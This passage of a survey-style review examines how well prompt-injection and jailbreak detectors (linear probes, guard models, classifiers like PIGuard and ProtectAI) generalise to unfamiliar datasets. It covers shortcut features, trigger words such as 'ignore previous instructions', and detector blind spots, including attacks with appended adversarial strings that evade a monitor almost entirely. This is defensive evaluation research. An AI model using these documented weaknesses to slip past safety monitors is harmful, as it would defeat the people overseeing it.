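Fomin reports that AUC is 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on datasets omitted from training than in cross-validation, though the rounded AUCs for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17. The four probes perform about equally well in cross-validation but differ clearly on omitted datasets. Using a larger model did not close the gap, as probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.910 on omitted datasets.

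An AUC of 0.83 to 0.92 is far above the 0.5 that guessing would give, so the probes learned a good deal that carries over to new data. The drop is also smaller than the worst one in the intrusion study, though Fomin's probes were trained on 16 other datasets and the intrusion detectors were trained on data from only one network.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison for each dataset separately. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

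| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

When a dataset has only one class, subtracting the accuracy from 100% gives the rate of missed attacks or false alarms. The share of password attacks the probe missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%, and the share of office emails it wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little.

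The largest gap is in Jayavibhav, where knowing which dataset a prompt came from reveals nothing about its label, so recognizing the dataset cannot fully explain the gap. The attacks and harmless prompts in Jayavibhav may differ in some accidental way that a probe can learn only by training on that dataset. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points across the mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code that is 95% attacks.

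Some of the fall in AUC may also come from how Fomin combined the scores. A dataset with only one class has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 datasets. This means that attacks scored by one classifier are compared with harmless prompts scored by another. If the two classifiers use different ranges of scores, AUC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The ranges did differ, since the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. However, ranking within single datasets suffered too, with an AUC of 0.994 for SafeGuard alone but 0.655 for BIPIA alone.

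The test may also have been too easy. For the models other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which layer to read by its accuracy on the omitted datasets, which is a mild form of biased parameter selection. The choice of layer can change accuracy greatly. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on BIPIA was 63% at layer 31 and 7% at layer 19.

The other reason is that some prompts appear in more than one dataset. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, and all of these came from datasets containing only harmless prompts. When Fomin leaves out one of those datasets, copies of its prompts remain in the training data. Removing them would probably lower the scores on omitted datasets and widen the gap. No attack had a copy in another dataset, so duplicates cannot have helped the probes recognise attacks.

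*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeats the procedure with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts, comparing several probe designs. The best design had an AUC of 0.998 on datasets included in training. Its AUC averaged 0.918 on the seven omitted datasets that contain both classes. Each of those seven AUCs comes from one classifier on one dataset, so differences in score range between classifiers cannot explain the drop. Accuracy varied far more with the choice of omitted dataset than with the probe design. Its standard deviation was 25 to 30 points across omitted datasets, compared with about one point across the folds of an ordinary cross-validation.

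Some developers have begun to run the test routinely. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) apply it to 16 public benchmarks in *Gate AI*, a vendor's report on its own detector. The detector scored well below its average on one benchmark when they left that benchmark out, which they attribute to its role-play format.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which cues fail to carry over, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This tool re-expresses a model's activations as a very long list of features, 131,072 in this case, of which only about 47 are active for any one token. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as "toxic role-play". Fomin trained a probe on the features, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn and measured how much of each feature's weight survived. The retention of feature $j$ is

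$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight when the probe trains on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The minimum picks out the dataset whose absence does the most damage. In this invented example, the probe trains on only three datasets.

| Feature | Weight with all data | Without Mosscap | Without Enron | Without WildJailbreak | Retention |
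|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a secret password | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.10 |
| Asks the model to ignore its rules | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

The password feature keeps a tenth of its weight when Mosscap is missing, so its value came almost entirely from that dataset. The other feature keeps at least four fifths whichever dataset is missing. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention, the share of its weight that it keeps, is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is a matter of choice, and on Llama the share would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

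Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they looked like good attack detectors. One of them kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset. The obvious check for shortcuts, comparing how often a feature occurs in each class, would have missed all six.

Retention also does not separate accidents of data collection from true signs of an attack that occurs in only one dataset. In the invented example, a request for a secret password really is a sign of a password attack, but the feature scores 0.10 because only Mosscap contains such attacks. This limitation matters for the real results because Mosscap accounts for more of the Llama shortcuts than any other dataset.

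If the shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should have changed the results on omitted datasets. Fomin removed all 14, and the probe's average AUC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, although Deepset rose 2.8 points and Jayavibhav fell 2.4. Fomin concludes that other features carry the same information, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Removing the 14 features was a weak test in any case. Among the 200 features with the largest weights, 43% fell below the same cut-off, so dozens of marked features remained. The experiment also used the probe on autoencoder features. The headline AUC of 0.912 came from the probe on raw activations, which does better on omitted datasets. Fomin's study is therefore much stronger evidence that cross-validation inflates scores than evidence of why it does.

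### Seven remedies that failed

Machine-learning researchers have standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on where its data came from. Fomin tried seven changes to training, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the seventh on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in accuracy on omitted datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the probe if a rival classifier can name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
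| Give small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small datasets slightly more weight | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

Four of the seven methods had little chance of working. Reweighting datasets or classes leaves every Mosscap example malicious and every Enron example harmless, so the classifier can still infer the label from the source. Fomin's probes also balanced the classes by default.

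Removing the 16 directions is a more informative test because it targets source identity directly, and it made the probe worse. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the loss came from those particular directions. They held 9.2% of the size of the probe's weights, against 0.4% for random directions, so the probe relied on them far more than chance would predict. Information about the source and information about the attack seem to overlap in the activations, so deleting one damages the other.

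None of the seven changes what the datasets contain. The malware experiments suggest collecting both classes from the same source, for example by adding harmless questions under the LIGHTHOUSE instructions. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that a similar change, training on matched harmless conversations, helped detectors of hijacked agents.

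*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) changes what the model is doing when the probe reads it, by adding a sentence after the user's text that asks the model to classify the text. This improved AUC on datasets left out of training in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, by up to about four points. Irrelevant sentences had no such effect. When Gemma probes were tested on a source they had not been trained on, the added sentence raised AUC from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama and Qwen probes already reached 0.93 and 0.96 without it, so they cannot have learned only to recognise sources.

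### Real differences between attacks

A probe could also fail on an omitted dataset because its training data contained no attacks of that kind, as happened with some apps in the 5G traffic data. The low score would then accurately reflect the difficulty of the task.

Fomin repeated the test with whole categories of attack left out of training, so that a probe tested on one set of jailbreaks had not trained on the other set either. If missing attack types caused the gap, this should have hurt performance much more than leaving out a single dataset.

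| Category | Accuracy, one dataset left out | Accuracy, whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For plain harmful requests, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy more than leaving out one dataset. For jailbreaks and hidden injections the extra loss was a percentage point or less, so training on one dataset in the category had hardly helped with another. Accuracy also varied widely within a category when only one dataset was left out. For example, it was 43% on one set of plain harmful requests and 91% on the other. Fomin takes this as a sign that formatting and style matter as well as the method of attack. But the categories are broad, so datasets in the same category may contain different kinds of attack. One of the two jailbreak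 sets is multilingual, and the injections appear in emails, code, tables and tool outputs.

Detection also depends on the model being probed. With one dataset left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none. Both probes had the same training prompts and were tested on the same attacks, so the difference must come from how the two models represent them.

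The opposite experiment omits a type of attack but keeps its source. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues did this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025). Their 13,735 ordinary prompts and nearly all of their 1,483 jailbreaks came from one collection. They sorted the jailbreaks by strategy, removed one strategy from training, fine-tuned the small language model BERT on the rest and tested it on the missing strategy.

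| Omitted strategy | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Posing as a superior model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claiming administrator ("sudo") mode | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Ethical appeal | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Recall on familiar strategies was 0.98, so it dropped very little on an unfamiliar strategy. Together with Fomin's results, this suggests that a new data source is harder for a classifier than a new type of attack.

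However, the omitted strategies may not have been so new to the classifiers. Hawkins and colleagues started from fewer than 300 strategy labels, only ten of them for ethical appeals, and labeled the rest with classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate, so some jailbreaks of the omitted type probably stayed in the training data under another label. Three of the five strategies also belong to one family. The two classes were also easy to tell apart, since a tree-based classifier using only word frequencies had an AUC of 0.986 on familiar strategies.

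Two newer studies have the same pattern. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from families missing from its training data, with no false alarms, but its harmless training and test prompts came from a random split of one pool. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on one of six injection types worked on the other five within the same benchmark, although their probability estimates were clearly worse than those of a probe trained on all six. A classifier can do well in such tests by recognising the familiar kind of harmless prompt and flagging everything else.

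Results are much worse when the harmless prompts change too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 800 plain harmful requests and 800 harmless instructions, then tested it on 12 families of jailbreak absent from the training data. Its average AUC across four models was between 0.88 and 0.95, close to Fomin's figures. But when the threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from real users, average recall was only 19% to 42%.

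Their study also contains the best evidence that the type of attack affects detection independently of the data's source. One attack family, SAA, puts a request into a template and appends a string of characters designed to defeat the model's safety training. The researchers built 850 SAA attacks from different harmful requests and used them to test MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of the attacks. When the researchers deleted the appended characters and kept everything else, it caught 97%. The requests came from the same sources both times, so their source cannot explain the difference.

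Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with SAA-style ones. On Llama-3, MTK's recall on the original SAA attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average recall on the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) also finds large differences between attack methods. Its probes predict whether a jailbreak attempt will succeed, not whether a prompt is a jailbreak attempt. When the researchers trained probes on nine of ten attack methods and tested them on the tenth, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Both classes consist of jailbreak attempts, so a probe cannot succeed by separating jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The task is also harder than detection, so the probes' accuracy cannot be compared directly with that of detectors.

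If attack methods differ this much, Fomin's second classifier probably identified the dataset partly by the attack itself. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use such differences to raise an alarm when a stream of attacks matches no known method. Their two monitors detected 46% and 65% of the new methods. Many methods therefore produce distinctive activations, but others resemble known ones.

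### Labels that mean different things

Pooling datasets also assumes that their labels mean the same thing, but "malicious" has several meanings in Fomin's benchmark. In AdvBench it means a request for harmful content. In Mosscap it means a request for something the developer has forbidden, which would be innocent under other instructions. Fomin lists political bias among the attack types in Deepset. A probe that learns one of these definitions well will make errors on a dataset that uses another, even if it relies on no shortcut.

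The definitions behind released detectors differ widely. On Fomin's data, Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 15.2% of attempts to extract the password, while ProtectAI's injection detector caught none of the harmful requests and all of the extraction attempts. An average over the whole benchmark would hide this contrast. Differing definitions do not explain every failure, because ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of the hidden injections even though it was built to find injections.

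BIPIA is the most doubtful case. Its attacks are instructions inserted into someone else's document, and some are as mild as a request to recommend a book. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) dropped these mild categories from a test of detectors because a detector is arguably right to score them low. BIPIA is the largest dataset in Fomin's benchmark and has the lowest AUC of the mixed ones. If many of its attack labels are disputable, part of the gap comes from the labels rather than the probes.

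Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes one at a time. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, did this for a related problem, detecting inputs unlike a classifier's training data. Leaving out whole datasets removed most of an improvement that ordinary tests had shown. They then varied only how much information the input carried about its class, and the inflation in the ordinary test results changed accordingly. A comparable experiment on prompts would keep the attacks and labels fixed and vary only whether a prompt's source predicts its class.

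### Released detectors on unfamiliar data

Fomin's procedure requires training a new classifier for every dataset, which takes minutes with a logistic regression but could take too much compute with a guard model. Most evidence on guard models and other released detectors therefore comes from testing them, without retraining, on data their developers probably did not use.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares guard models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 that the researchers wrote themselves. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. All the other models also did worse on the new prompts. The models may have been trained on some of the public prompts, the researchers may have written harder prompts than the benchmarks contain, or both. We can't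 tell which from the size of the drop.

Biswas set the thresholds of three small detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta, so that each flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in a single dataset. At those same thresholds, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks in other kinds of data. The datasets shared no near-copies, so none of the better results came from repeated prompts.

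In the widest comparison, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 released injection detectors on BIPIA and on the tool outputs of two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. At a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

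PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others, so training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it in an unfamiliar kind of document. The best detector on both agent benchmarks came from Horizon-Labs. Its training data did not overlap with any of the three benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on inputs that look like an agent's. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA's emails, tables and code.

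## Controlled edits and simple baselines that show which cues are used

A controlled edit can show which cues a classifier takes from its training sources, while leaving out a dataset can show only that it depends on those sources. The researcher changes one property of a text, keeps the rest the same and checks whether the verdict changes. If a classifier flags both "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?", it must be responding to the sentence frame or to something else the two questions share. If it flags "How do I kill a Python process?", the word "kill" is the likely cause, and changing it to "stop" would test that.

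Like the VulDeePecker experiment, several of these studies also use a simple baseline, usually a classifier that only counts words and so cannot capture what a request means.

### Probes that respond to the sentence frame

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used both methods on probes for Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Each probe took the activations at a prompt's last token as input and was trained on one malicious and one harmless dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then tested probes trained with Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, on datasets not used in training. These are the results for two of the seven models.

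| Monitored model | Malicious training data | Accuracy, same datasets | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

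One of these probes missed every harmful prompt in HarmBench. This is far worse than any of Fomin's averages, partly because Fomin's probes were trained on 16 datasets and these were trained on two. The measures also differ. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a probe can score every harmful prompt below its threshold while still ranking most of them above harmless ones.

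The form of the prompts may explain some of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, so a probe could have learned that commands are harmless. The probes can't have relied on that rule alone, because Dolly also contains many questions and the probes passed most of it.

Naive Bayes, a classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and short word sequences, reached 0.84 to 1.00 accuracy on the original dataset pairs, and above 0.95 on most of them. This test was therefore too easy to show whether the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

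For the controlled edit, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the malicious prompts so that each kept its grammar and length but asked for something harmless. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still trained on the original prompts. On the rewritten ones the right answer is "harmless", so accuracy here means the share of prompts that a probe passes, and a low figure means many false alarms. (A table caption in the paper describes accuracy on these prompts as high, but the figures and the main text fit only this reading.)

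The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca correctly labelled only 20.6% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench prompts as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased these rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing their sentence structure, the same probe labelled 96.0% of them correctly. Across all the models and datasets, probes correctly labelled between 8% and 37% of the harmless rewrites. Wang and colleagues also paraphrased the rewrites for six combinations of model and dataset, and the probes labelled 83% to 100% of those paraphrases correctly.

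Harmless content in the old frame set off the probes, and the same content in a new frame mostly did not. Wang and colleagues did not report results for harmful content in a new frame. If the probes had still caught harmful prompts paraphrased this way, they would have to be using content too, but the results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that they would have missed many.

Some of the edits are also strange. GPT-4o had instructions to use replacements that sound like the original words, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A phrase like this may trigger a probe because it closely resembles a harmful one, so the false alarm rate on natural harmless requests could be lower.

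Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words with XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process, and contrasting harmful prompts. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts, whereas the probes in the table above flagged only 6% to 21% of Dolly. But XSTest prompts differ from Dolly in more than their vocabulary, and nobody removed the alarming words to see whether the verdicts changed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of words than the rewriting experiment is about the effect of frames.

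Wang and colleagues got much better results by asking the monitored models whether a prompt was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B identified 99.5% of HarmBench this way, while probes on its activations had caught 29.0% or 7.5%. The information was in the model, but the probes had not learned to use it. Wang and colleagues did not report how this prompted classifier handled the rewritten prompts or XSTest, so their paper does not show whether it also relies on frames and trigger words.

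### Training data without hard negatives

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes inherently learn superficial patterns, after finding that the failures persisted with other layers and other types of classifier. But they trained all their probes with everyday instructions or questions as the harmless class. A probe that flagged every sentence shaped like an AdvBench prompt would have made almost no mistakes in training, because the data contained few if any harmless prompts of that shape. The experiments therefore show what probes learn from such data, but testing whether they can learn something less superficial would require different training data.

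*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes trained on XSTest, where alarming words occur in both classes. The best text-only classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. So probes can pick up more than vocabulary when vocabulary doesn't determine the label. The improvement transferred poorly to OR-Bench, a similar dataset that other researchers built differently. There the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

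The best-controlled comparison concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* starts with the usual test, in which the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. On this test, a baseline that used only four numbers for the position in the conversation and three for text lengths had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98.

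The researchers then built three harmless counterparts for each attack. The first was the same moment in the same task without the injection. The second kept the injection's formatting but put it around a harmless notice, and the third replaced the injection with a harmless instruction to a human reader. The researchers trained one type of classifier twice, once on the usual data and once with the first two kinds of counterpart added. The table gives the median share of harmless cases flagged across six models, in applications seen during training.

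| Harmless test case | Usual training data | With matched harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 59% | 17% |
| Injection's formatting, harmless notice | 95% | 11% |
| Instruction to a human reader | 81% | 33% |

Since the classifier stayed the same, the training data must have caused the improvement. The improvement even extended to instructions to human readers, which were in neither version's training data. Adding only the counterparts without an injection did little to correct the formatting shortcut, while adding only the formatted notices removed most of it, so each kind of harmless example mainly corrected the shortcut it was built for.

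In applications that were new to the probe, false alarms stayed low, but it flagged 58% of the attacks that came as plain text, without the formatting. The same classifier trained on the usual data flagged 89%. Part of this difference comes from the threshold, because scores were lower overall in new applications.

Better data may still leave probes with little advantage over text classifiers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared the two on harmful and harmless prompts that were reworded, framed persuasively or wrapped in jailbreak-style text. It used 15 models and gave every classifier the same training examples. A baseline using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that few texts contain, was better at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones than Latent Guard, a published activation-based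 detector, on every model. Ordinary probes that read the end of the user's request did about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning.

A probe that read the activations just before the model began its reply worked better. Mishra and colleagues set its threshold to give as many false alarms as the model's own refusals. At that threshold, the probe caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the refusals caught 32%. But its scores closely followed whether the model was going to refuse. A probe of this kind therefore adds least on requests the model is fully willing to answer, which are the ones where a provider most needs it.

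### Trigger words in injection detectors

Injection detectors are a natural place to look for trigger words, because many attacks contain phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the NotInject test set to measure the effect. They ranked every word by how often it occurs in harmless prompts and again by how often it occurs in attacks, and calculated

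$$\Delta r(w) = R_b(w) - R_m(w)$$

where $R_b(w)$ is the word's rank in the harmless data and $R_m(w)$ its rank in the attacks, with 1 for the most common word. A word that ranks 2,000th in harmless prompts and 50th in attacks scores 1,950 and becomes a candidate. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed candidates that had nothing to do with attacks, which left 113 trigger words.

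GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, 113 sentences for each number, and the researchers checked all 339 by hand. The table shows how some of the detectors performed on these sentences and on ordinary harmless prompts. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Injections caught |
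|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

The effect of trigger words is clearest in ProtectAI's detector, which flagged NotInject prompts three times as often as ordinary ones. Prompt Guard flagged nearly everything, so trigger words explain only part of its false alarms. Llama Guard 3 had almost no false alarms on NotInject, but it was not built to find injections and missed most of them.

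Li and Liu's own detector, InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard), did badly on AgentDojo in Liu's comparison. To find its trigger words, they gave a first version of it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences around random combinations of the flagged tokens, and Li and Liu retrained the detector from scratch with these sentences added to the training data. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of injections it caught rose slightly. When they instead continued training the first version on the new sentences, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject prompts.

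Li and Liu stress that they did not train on NotInject, but the new training sentences are very similar to it. GPT-4o-mini generated both from the same instructions, with one to three suspicious words per sentence. The retrained detector may have improved more at recognising this kind of sentence than at judging trigger words in general.

A later test gives some support to that suspicion. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing NotInject's trigger words for six kinds of assistant, such as travel and shopping assistants. InjecGuard flagged over 98% of these requests for five of the assistants and 0.9% for the sixth, which answers questions about Python. GPT-4o flagged between 3% and 13%, but it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the prompts.

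InjecGuard's results in this test are extreme enough to need checking. For the same five assistants, it missed over 98% of the attacks, so it got almost every prompt wrong. A detector that relied entirely on trigger words could produce these results, because Kholkar and Ahuja had GPT-4o reword the attacks to avoid such words. Swapped labels in the scoring would also produce them.

### Word weights and stress tests in PIDS-Bench

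In *PIDS-Bench*, published in September, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors on their main dataset of 35,000 prompts, about half of them injections. One was a TF-IDF classifier, and the other two were small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. On held-out prompts from the same data, their F1 scores were 0.966, 0.983 and 0.988 respectively, so the TF-IDF classifier, which relies on word counts, scored only about two points below the best language model.

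The TF-IDF classifier is a logistic regression, so its weights can be read directly. A word with weight $w$ and a TF-IDF value of $x$ in a prompt multiplies the odds that the prompt is an attack by $e^{wx}$. For example, "disregard" has a weight of 5.18, so with a TF-IDF value of 0.2 it multiplies the odds by $e^{5.18 \times 0.2}$, or about 2.8. These were the words related to security or instructions with the largest weights.

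| Word | Weight | Word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool | 5.88 | directives | 4.86 |
| internal | 5.83 | instructions | 4.53 |
| disregard | 5.18 | context | 4.53 |
| system | 5.11 | concealed | 4.49 |
| guidelines | 5.03 | hidden | 4.06 |

Only a few of these words suggest an attack by themselves. "Tool", "system" and "context" are everyday words for people who build software with language models. Shire and Kim left the highest-weighted words out of the table because they were common words such as "and", "the" and "you". These common words are not evidence of an attack, and their weights probably reflect differences in style between the sources of the attacks and the sources of the harmless prompts.

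To measure over-flagging, Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. They wrote 600 and took 872 from public collections. In a sample of 200, one reviewer confirmed 197 as harmless, and a second agreed on all but one. Words such as "disregard" or "instructions" occurred in 23% of the public prompts. The TF-IDF classifier assigned a 0.85 probability of being an attack to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

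| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Public prompts about security flagged | Prompts written for the test flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa gave about a third of these harmless prompts a probability above 0.9. No threshold for any of the three detectors kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts.

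The sentence frame mattered here too. Among the public prompts, DeBERTa flagged 59% of those with an explicit command structure, such as asking the model to act as someone, and 25% of the others. The difference remained within a single source, so it doesn't come only from mixing collections. This compares different prompts rather than edited versions of the same one, but it agrees with the rewriting experiment by Wang and colleagues.

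Shire and Kim then tried a remedy like the one in InjecGuard, adding 419 hard negatives to the training data. DeBERTa's false alarms fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. DistilBERT showed the same pattern, with a somewhat larger drop on the public prompts. Varying the number of hard negatives between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. The detectors had learned to pass one style of harmless prompt, but this did not extend to prompts from other sources. Shire and Kim did not try hard negatives from public collections, which might have worked better.

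Style may have contributed in another way. GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased all the harmless training prompts from public collections, so the detectors were trained on few harmless requests in people's own words. But unfamiliar human wording can't be the full explanation, because DeBERTa flagged 37% of the test prompts from LMSYS, a collection of real chats, and only 5% of those from Dolly, which people had also written.

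All three detectors had a recall of at least 96% on attacks disguised by changes to individual characters. The training data contained the same kinds of disguises, so this result is little evidence that the detectors would catch new ones.

Changes of subject caused more errors. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of injections phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 44% of those about programming. It also flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts, though this figure varied widely between training runs. TF-IDF, the simpler model, had the same rate of false alarms on legal texts but caught 92% of the injections about programming.

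Format changes caused the worst false alarms. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the over-flagging test and put them in a data format, surrounded them with other text, or added an official-sounding prefix. DeBERTa had flagged 38% of the whole over-flagging set, but it flagged 72%, 80% and 92% of the altered prompts, respectively. The prefix could make some borderline prompts look like real attacks, and nobody independently checked the labels after the changes.

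### Guard models and the words they react to

The results are different for general guard models. *Safety Reconstructed*, the September 2026 paper that proposes the guard model LLaDA-Guard, tests eight of them on NotInject. This table gives the number of false alarms for seven of the eight among the 113 prompts at each level.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
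|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 (1.77%) | 6 (5.31%) | 12 (10.62%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 (3.54%) |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 (2.65%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 (2.65%) |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 (1.77%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.88%) |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LLaDA-Guard also had no false alarms. Only Granite Guardian clearly responds to the number of trigger words. For the others, the increase is at most four prompts, too few to establish a trend. These models are much larger than most injection detectors, and their developers trained them on many kinds of harm.

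However, NotInject's trigger words come from injections, and these guard models are mostly trained to detect other things. Requests for a weapon don't typically contain "ignore", so a guard model could pass NotInject and still rely on trigger words. The harmless prompts described earlier, such as the question about killing a mosquito, are a better test because they contain words associated with the harms the models were trained to detect. The largest Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of them, about as many as WildGuard, and the smaller version of Granite Guardian flagged 72%. Llama Guard 3 flagged almost none, so a guard model can largely avoid the problem.

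*Safety Reconstructed* also reports a controlled edit that swaps the whole prompt. The researchers paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked the guard models to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses judged unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3. It hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. A provider that uses one of the first three to check responses would block some harmless answers because of what the user asked.

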